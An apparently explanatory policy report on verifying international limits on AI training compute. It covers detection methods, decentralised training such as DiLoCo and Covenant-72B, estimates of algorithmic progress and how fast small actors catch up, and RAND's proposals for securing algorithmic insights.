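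Software may also be able to recognise training from power use, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. When large training runs are rare, a classifier this accurate can still raise more false alarms than true ones. If 100 jobs out of 10,000 are large training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it finds 95 of the runs and raises 495 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to disguise their work.

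Power use is a good sign of the largest training runs but a poor sign of smaller ones. The estimates of Grok 4's electricity use and chip time imply about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a thousand H100s would draw about 1.3 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives for a big aluminium smelter. Infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared site, but they can't show whether its computers are training a model or simulating molecules. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would produce false alarms.

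For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends putting more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that they stayed there. This needs no new technology, but it does need many inspectors and the consent of whoever controls the site. Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, even if they have nothing to hide.

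People who work on a secret project are the other source of information available now. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87% with 200 people, but only 18% with 20. A government that runs a secret project will choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talks, so the true chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues therefore consider whistleblower programmes and interviews easy to set up but uncertain in effect.

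### Monitoring on and around the chips

The chips could provide better evidence. An H100 already contains counters that record how many operations it performs, but they are designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware (built-in control software). The counters might be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

A stronger version would put dedicated security circuits on the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small blocks each hold an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops functioning properly when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. The difficulty is how long this would take. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the circuits and another four years to get enough of the new chips into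 use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Every chip sold in the meantime would lack the circuits and might eventually have to be replaced.

Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner, since owners could add some to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues consider two kinds. A network tap copies the data chips exchange, so trusted computers can check whether it fits the declared job. Analog sensors measure signals such as power draw, which indicates how much work the chips are doing. Both sides would have to inspect the devices, because each would suspect the other of tampering with them or using them to spy.

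Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheaters to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip systems until much more research is done. Ansari is more pessimistic, because the methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed and may not be ready while chipmaking is still concentrated in a few companies.

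Even if it worked perfectly, Baker and colleagues' system would also be too coarse to enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit in the strictest proposals. They designed it for thousands of chips working for months, and at 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

### Telling training from inference

An authority that wants to restrict training needs to detect it while letting inference continue on the same chips. Switching off the large data centres would restrict training, but it would also stop everything people use AI for, including harmless models already in service.

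Training and inference differ in how much data the chips exchange. In ordinary training, chips working on separate batches of data must combine their changes to the model after every step, which can amount to hundreds of gigabytes. In inference, the user sends and receives text, which is tiny by comparison. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently train a model together. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

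The idea has two weaknesses. First, 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in under eight months, so they are not harmless by themselves. Second, newer training methods need far less communication, and Ansari found no quantitative analysis of how slow the outside connections would have to be.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. A model makes many attempts at a problem, which is inference, then software scores them and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by the start-up Prime Intellect, the chips making attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A monitor could correctly classify most of the chips in such a project as doing inference and still miss that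 they were helping to train a model.

Another approach is to make the operator account for all the work its chips did. During training, a developer would save the weights at intervals and record the data used in between. An inspector could pick an interval at random, rerun it and check whether the result matched the saved weights. The developer would not want to hand over its weights, so the rerun could take place in a small cluster that both sides had secured and that would reveal only whether the check passed. Researchers still have to find reliable ways to spot data or code designed to fool the check.

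The operator must then show that it had too little chip time left over for a prohibited run. In a very large data centre, even a small gap in the accounting could leave enough. If an operator with 100,000 H100s can account for 98% of their time, the remaining 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which could perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than was used to train GPT-4.

Modern chips can also help protect private work. An H100 can run software in a protected area and sign a statement of what it ran, without revealing the data. Ansari says this did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, which includes all large training runs. Similar protections on ordinary processors have repeatedly had security flaws. So inspectors can already learn a good deal if operators let them see the code. If they can't see it and a determined state is trying to deceive them, confirming that a large data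 centre is not training anything is still a research problem.

### How scattered training works

All these methods are easier to apply when a run takes place in one large building, but some runs are now split between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. Five gigawatts is hard to find in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* observes. These runs shouldn't be much harder to detect, because every site is still enormous. Runs on many small clusters joined by the ordinary internet are more troublesome.

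The usual method of training a model across scattered sites is too slow over home internet connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and after each step the sites average their proposed changes to the model. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo that makes the exchanges much rarer. It works as follows:

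1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for many steps, perhaps several hundred.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find out how far it has moved.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights, and then start again.

If θ is the shared set of weights, θ_m the weights at site *m* after training alone, and M the number of sites, a simple version of the update is

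new θ = θ − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m)

where α controls the size of the update. For example, suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, with an average of 0.15. If α is 1, the new shared weight is 0.85, which is just the average of the two results. DiLoCo gets better models by adding momentum, which means that each update also carries on some of the movement from earlier ones.

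To see how much time this saves, take a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) at two bytes each. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits, so sending them over a link of one gigabit a second takes 1,120 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, they spend 99% of their time waiting. If they exchange weights after every 500 steps, they train for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 1,120, so waiting takes up only about 18% of the total. (This assumes the link can send and receive at full speed simultaneously. If it can't, the share is about 31%.)

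Compression reduces the wait further. The sites training Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, sent only the largest one in every 64 changes and rounded each of those to two bits. Each site carried any unsent part of a change, slightly reduced, forward to the next exchange. This would cut the 1,120 seconds in the example to about 15, including the time to send information about which weights to change.

Less frequent exchanges lower the model's quality, because the sites' copies of it drift apart while they train alone. In the DiLoCo experiments, the loss was small with up to 500 steps between exchanges, but it grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the same pattern continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. Nobody has tried anything close to that many sites, so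 the figure is a guess based on much smaller experiments.

The original method also makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, removes this wait. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, provided there are enough, and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, a chip failed somewhere every 13 seconds. A run organised as a single group did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for one divided into 16 groups. Google designed the method to cope with broken hardware, but it would also help a run survive if the police closed one of its sites. To stop the run, they would have to find the central program or most of the sites.

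### The largest runs so far

Most of the largest training runs over the internet are public projects by start-ups that want to offer an alternative to the big AI companies. The table compares models from three of these runs with two models trained in ordinary data centres. Each FLOP figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces of words a model trains on), a standard approximation. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) ran the tests and reported the scores in *Covenant-72B*.

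| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

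INTELLECT-1, from 2024, used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience, which followed in 2025, the largest distributed training run up to then, but the model did no better than guessing on this exam.

Covenant-72B was a big improvement. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part over the run. Each had eight or more Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, so they lost less than 6% of their time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, and a program checked whether each contribution improved the model.

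Covenant-72B beats both data-centre models on MMLU but does worse than either on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After further training as a chatbot, it scored 63.9% on school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's chatbot. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models used different data and training recipes, so the scores can't isolate the effect of scattering the run. The scores do show that a scattered run can produce a respectable model by the standards of 2023, when Llama 2 came out, though Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

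*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports training a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a network of one gigabit a second. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company involved in the work, calls this the largest decentralised model on record and says it has begun to retrain it in public. The company bases the record on parameters alone, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. The model would have needed about 740 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's FLOP.

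Other projects try to include weaker hardware. In June 2026, the start-up Pluralis trained a model with eight billion parameters on thousands of mixed processors, some in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). The article, by an advocate of decentralised AI, claims that every major objection to the approach has now been answered, but a model of this size is much too small to show that.

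### How far it can scale

Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because it expects volunteers and start-ups to struggle to assemble enough chips. It doesn't think internet speeds will be the main obstacle.

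Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to estimate how large decentralised training runs could become. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is about as much as GPT-4's training took, though the comparison is rough because AI training puts different demands on hardware. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI infers from these cases that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were at the end of 2025. It says rapid growth could continue for another three to six years, but at twentyfold a year, runs would reach that limit in one to three.

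Decentralised runs could cross a fixed compute threshold without ever reaching the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If training compute for such runs grew twentyfold a year, a successor would pass 10^24 FLOP after three months and the European threshold of 10^25 after about a year. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit what governments can regulate by watching large data centres.

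Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls on chips still matter, because scattering a run doesn't reduce the number of chips needed and usually increases it. The companies with the most chips will therefore probably stay ahead. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. It could keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies, and it could let hospitals and other organisations help train a model without handing over their private data.

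### Finding a scattered run

Public projects like Covenant-72B are easy to find because they have to advertise for participants. An organisation that secretly spreads a run over several clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring, is harder to detect. Five clusters of 16 H100s each, the largest size that the proposed treaty would leave unmonitored, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, or slightly longer allowing for the loss of quality. Each Covenant-72B participant had the equivalent of at least 18 H100s by the American export rating, just over that limit.

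One of several responses Barnett discusses is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model and the extra numbers that training requires, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. The 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s are enough for about 80 billion parameters, and a lower limit would restrict sites to smaller models. But developers can move some of the numbers to ordinary memory when the chips don't need them, as Covenant-72B's developers did. They can also divide one model among many sites, as Pluralis does to use small machines. A memory limit would also prevent people from running large models that are legal.

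Governments could instead start monitoring clusters at a lower number of chips. A secret run would then need more sites, which would make it harder to organise. But Baker and colleagues warn that a much lower threshold could be impractically intrusive if it covered consumer hardware.

A third possibility is that internet providers could look for the regular bursts of traffic that sites produce when they exchange their changes to the model. Kryś and colleagues think this might work if cloud companies also shared information about which clusters communicate with each other. But INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and compression makes the bursts smaller. Barnett expects competent adversaries could evade this monitoring, and suggests intelligence agencies might have to look for the operations directly.

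Records of who bought the chips may be more useful than any of these, because they don't depend on how the sites communicate. An organisation that can't recruit strangers has to buy, rent or steal its hardware, and a register could show that it has acquired several small clusters. But the register would have to include those small clusters, and it would miss smuggled chips and chips sold before it began. If projects like Pluralis's become able to train much larger models on gaming computers, a complete register would have to include machines in people's homes.

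## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

Limits on computing power work best while training dangerous AI requires a lot of it. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods and prepare better data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Its speed affects how long an actor with few chips must wait before it can train what only the largest companies can train today.

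### How long a small actor has to wait

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor r each year. After t years it is C0/r^t. An actor that can afford B FLOP reaches the capability once the requirement has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C0/B) / ln(r) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take C0 as 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, and B as 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is what 16 H100s can do in a year. (Grok 4 is only an example of an expensive model.) C0 is then 2,500 times B, and the logarithm of 2,500 is 7.82. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the wait is 7.82/1.10, or 7.1 years.

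An actor with a fixed budget in dollars also gains from cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, so r in the formula becomes 1.5r. Cheaper hardware doesn't help an actor legally limited to 16 H100-equivalents. The table gives the wait in years for four budgets.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | One H100 | 16 H100s | 80 H100s | $500,000, with cheaper hardware each year |
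|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 6-fold | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 16-fold | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The size of the budget has a limited effect on the wait, because the formula uses the budget's logarithm. Reducing the number of unmonitored chips from 16 to one would add 2.5 years at threefold progress, but only eight months at sixtyfold. Training thresholds also go out of date quickly. At sixfold progress, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall within two years to 2.8 × 10^22, an amount 16 H100s can perform in seven weeks, to keep out the same capabilities.

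The calculation assumes that the rate is constant and is the same for large and small runs. It also assumes that the actor has suitable data and learns new methods as soon as anyone else does, which secrecy might prevent. The resulting date is when a one-year run could start, so the model would be finished a year later. The date also depends heavily on the actor's skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for a given capability. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a developer that needs 61 times as much as the most efficient one is 2.3 years behind it.

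### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to three. The study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now calls this assumption clearly false. He mentions an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the error could have distorted the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

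The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests of AI soon become too easy, so the team combined 38 of them into a single scale. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models, they fitted the equation

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute:

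capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. When b rises, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. The result depends heavily on k, which the team estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. If k were half as large, the same rise in b would cut the compute needed 36-fold a year instead of sixfold. The team's own range is twofold to fiftyfold a year.

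The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used models released between 2023 and 2025 and a combined index of ten tests. For each level on the index, he tracked how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach it fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by his judgment was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

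The estimates in Scher's full post are noisy, with rates at individual capability levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate arises partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in training methods. Scher forecasts a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. One commenter called the method unreliable, but still expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, to fall about thirteenfold in a year. Scher predicted it would fall to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply.

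The estimates differ so much partly because they cover different things. The 2024 study covered only the main phase of training, while Scher included later improvements, such as teaching a model to reason. He also included distilled models, which Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude. And newer models may do well on tests because their developers prepared them for those tests, or because they use more compute per answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a model the company had released seven and a half months earlier, though it was trained with a tenth of the compute. That is equivalent to 40-fold progress a year, but the new model wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to run.

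Scher's broad definition is the right one for an actor that follows close behind the leaders and can learn from their models. It would fit less well under a treaty that also stopped the leaders, because followers would have no new models to learn from. Most other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Ho now guesses tenfold, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold.

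Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by better methods alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain comes from better data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) supports this by comparing old and new models and datasets, though the paper calls it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. GPT-2 learned mostly from about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb are much larger, and their makers use software to pick out the most useful text. UltraFineWeb is public, so small groups can benefit from it as soon as large companies do.

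### Do small builders get the same gains?

Better data is one explanation for the million-fold figure. The other is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. If such improvements account for most of the progress, small actors will have to wait much longer than the table suggests.

The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The team tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made a 7.9-fold difference. Adding published estimates for improvements the team couldn't test, including better data, raised the total to 76-fold, which is still almost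 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

The team then compared two network designs at several sizes: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, the team estimates that the change of design cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more in larger runs, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and other improvements by a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, however, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

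Twentyfold in ten years is about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, the actor with 16 H100s would wait 26 years instead of seven, or 11 years with a fixed sum of money and cheaper hardware. However, 2.1-fold a year is the better figure for this actor, and it gives a wait of 10.5 years, because in a year 16 H100s perform far more than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues find the larger gain. The same chips can perform 10^16 operations in under two seconds, so the small builders in the paper are much smaller than the ones a treaty would have to address.

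A more serious problem with using past rates is that they can include gains that come only from building bigger models. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only built bigger versions would seem to improve every year compared with an LSTM. An actor that already uses a Transformer and can't afford a bigger one gains nothing from this. Without another design change like the Transformer, only the smaller improvements are left. Even if their whole 2.6-fold gain came after 2017, it would amount to 1.17-fold a year, and the wait would be about 50 years.

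That is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out better data and everything since 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam with about the same training compute. Epoch AI infers from this that progress is twofold to fivefold a year, though the newer model may have learned from a stronger one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, which seems to conflict with the idea that large developers gain most. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for big runs are long extrapolations. Their results are a good reason to doubt that a small group working alone could match the 16-fold or 60-fold rate, but weaker evidence that it would make almost no progress.

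### More actors catch up while the leaders pull ahead

Falling costs help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) separate two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can use the same improvements to push further ahead.

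Suppose that progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year for everyone, and that the leader also increases its compute fivefold a year, as frontier developers have done recently. After 4.4 years, the group with 16 H100s can train a model as good as Grok 4, even though the leader by then uses almost three million times as much compute as the group, up from 2,500 times.

Followers with more compute than the group with 16 chips would catch up sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a company with a tenth of the leader's original compute could match the original model in 1.3 years. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* calls the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many less wealthy groups the "critical period", which governments can use to prepare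 defences. A government that plans for the group with 16 chips could therefore have much less time than it expects.

According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whether a growing lead in compute matters depends on how one measures capability. The paper compares two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates. If the measure has a maximum, as a test score does, both developers approach it and the gap in their performance eventually disappears. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap grows forever. On a measure with no maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some mild conditions on the shape of the curve.

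The same improvement can look small on one measure and large on another. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. For a model that already succeeds 98% of the time, that raises the score to 99%. But if a task has many steps that must all succeed, halving the error rate on each step lets the model complete tasks about twice as long. In chess, programs keep getting stronger, but one running on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

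Some AI capabilities become dangerous at a fixed level. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, the existence of a much better model elsewhere doesn't make the weapon less deadly. For such capabilities, the access effect, in which falling costs let more actors reach a given capability, is decisive. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls would then delay an adversary rather than hold it back permanently, provided that the adversary still benefits from some progress in methods and hardware. The adversary may fall further behind for a long time before it catches up.

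A lead is still useful if the leader can use it for protection. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where the best models might detect attacks by weaker ones. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. For other dangers, the harm an attacker can do may depend on how many targets it can reach, or on whether it can adapt faster than the defenders, rather than on reaching a fixed level of capability. In those cases, the leaders' advantage could last.

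### How much compute new methods need

Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress by limiting the compute available for research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines what such a limit would have prevented. It estimates how much compute the original papers' experiments used for 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in under two hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of FLOP, although some of these needed many chips for a short time. For example, the work on ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many processors, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

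Barnett considers capping either the total operations a researcher can use or the speed of their hardware. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at the speed of eight H100s, would have prevented only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He also doubts that American export controls slow rival states' research into better methods, because those states probably have enough hardware for it.

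These figures could be too low or too high as estimates of the compute researchers needed. They leave out failed experiments and later work to check that a method still helped in large models, so the true amounts of compute used were higher. But researchers had little reason to save compute, and with less of it they might have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

Caps may have more effect in future. The compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Gundlach and colleagues add that some improvements look modest in small experiments and show their value only in large ones, so researchers without enough compute might never recognise them.

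But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term cap on compute might also lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Inspectors are least likely to find small runs, so a cap could slow progress at the frontier while making unmonitored clusters more dangerous, unless governments also restricted this research.

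### Why the rate may change

The formula counts only training compute, but a model can also do better by using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did as well on some tests as if they had been trained with about ten times as much compute. A single tenfold saving would bring the date in the formula forward by 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, or 1.3 years if it is sixfold. Using more compute per answer shifts some of the cost from training to inference, which small actors can more easily afford because they can pay for one task at a time. Scher's post cites a study in which AI-written attacks on software cost about $24 per success.

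More inference can't replace training indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues report that its benefits eventually diminish, and that they diminish sharply on tests of how long a task a model can complete. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed inference workload falls at least fourfold each year as hardware and methods improve. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so a small group might soon be able to afford a task that it can't afford now.

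AI systems that do AI research could have a larger effect, because each improvement might help to produce the next. Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how much research each improvement takes. Suppose that doubling total research effort multiplies training efficiency by 2^λ. If AI does the research, progress speeds up when λ is above 1, because each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next round faster, and slows down when λ is below 1.

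Published estimates of λ lie on both sides of 1. Ho says that many of them assume threefold progress a year, so using his own tenfold figure would raise them. But they also attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers, and correcting that would lower them. He thinks runaway progress is somewhat unlikely, mainly because he expects compute to be a bottleneck.

Some evidence from 2026 points towards faster progress. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These results are impressive, but none measures how much AI can improve AI training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage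 of training data would slow the acceleration of progress but not stop it.

There are also reasons to expect progress to slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a model in which better methods improve capabilities only while developers have enough training compute to use them. In this model, capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing, however good the methods became. The recent rates may also have depended on a hiring boom. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of roughly 140% a year in AI laboratories' staff since the release of ChatGPT. Laboratories can't keep more than doubling their staff every year, so AI might have to do much of the additional research just to maintain the present pace. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a limit on compute would restrict how many of them an actor could run.

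If the requirement falls sixfold a year (r = 6), the actor with 16 H100s waits 4.4 years. Doubling the pace of progress squares r, so if AI research doubled the pace, the requirement would fall 36-fold a year and the wait would be 2.2 years. If scarce compute and slower hiring halved the pace, the wait would be 8.7 years.

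## Keeping research insights secret

A builder with few chips can benefit from methods that reduce the compute needed for training only if it learns them, and the companies that discover them could keep them secret. If everything the leaders discover reached everyone else ten months late, and the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the group with 16 H100s would wait 5.2 years instead of 4.4 before it could train a model like Grok 4. This kind of secrecy adds a fixed delay, and it would hold the group back for longer only if some important methods never reached others.

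*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to keep such methods secret. It covers insights that improve the main phase of training, that improve a model afterwards (for example, by training it on people's ratings of its answers), or that make a finished model run faster or give better answers. It does not cover model weights, raw data or anything already public.

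### Why insights are hard to guard

A company can keep its model weights on a few secure servers, because most employees can use the model without holding a copy. But researchers have to know an idea to work with it, so insights end up in people's heads, source code, documents, chat messages and slides, often in several of these at once. An insight may also fit in a sentence, while a terabyte of weights takes up as much space as about 300 million pages of plain text.

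Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of an insight. The first four in the table affect how hard the insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it.

| Property | When the problem is worst |
|---|---|
| Size | The insight is short enough to remember |
| Access | Many employees need it for their work |
| Medium | It exists in several forms and places |
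| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from the product |
| Transferability | It works on other models and other hardware |
| Shelf life | It will stay useful for years, and rivals are unlikely to find it soon |

Valuable insights can be small and simple. The central idea of the Transformer is short, and experts who advised the RAND team said an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

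Anyone with enough chips to run a model can use its stolen weights immediately. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later, but only if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Large-scale training methods are therefore most useful to rival companies and states. Small groups gain more from techniques that improve an existing open-weight model with little compute, such as better prompts or a short round of extra training.

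### Five levels of protection

The RAND team lists 44 ways to steal an insight, from exploiting out-of-date software to an armed break-in. Most come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights, but the team added six, including approaching former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, and thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code can also cause leaks by showing employees things they have no permission to see.

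The team proposes five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need to know |
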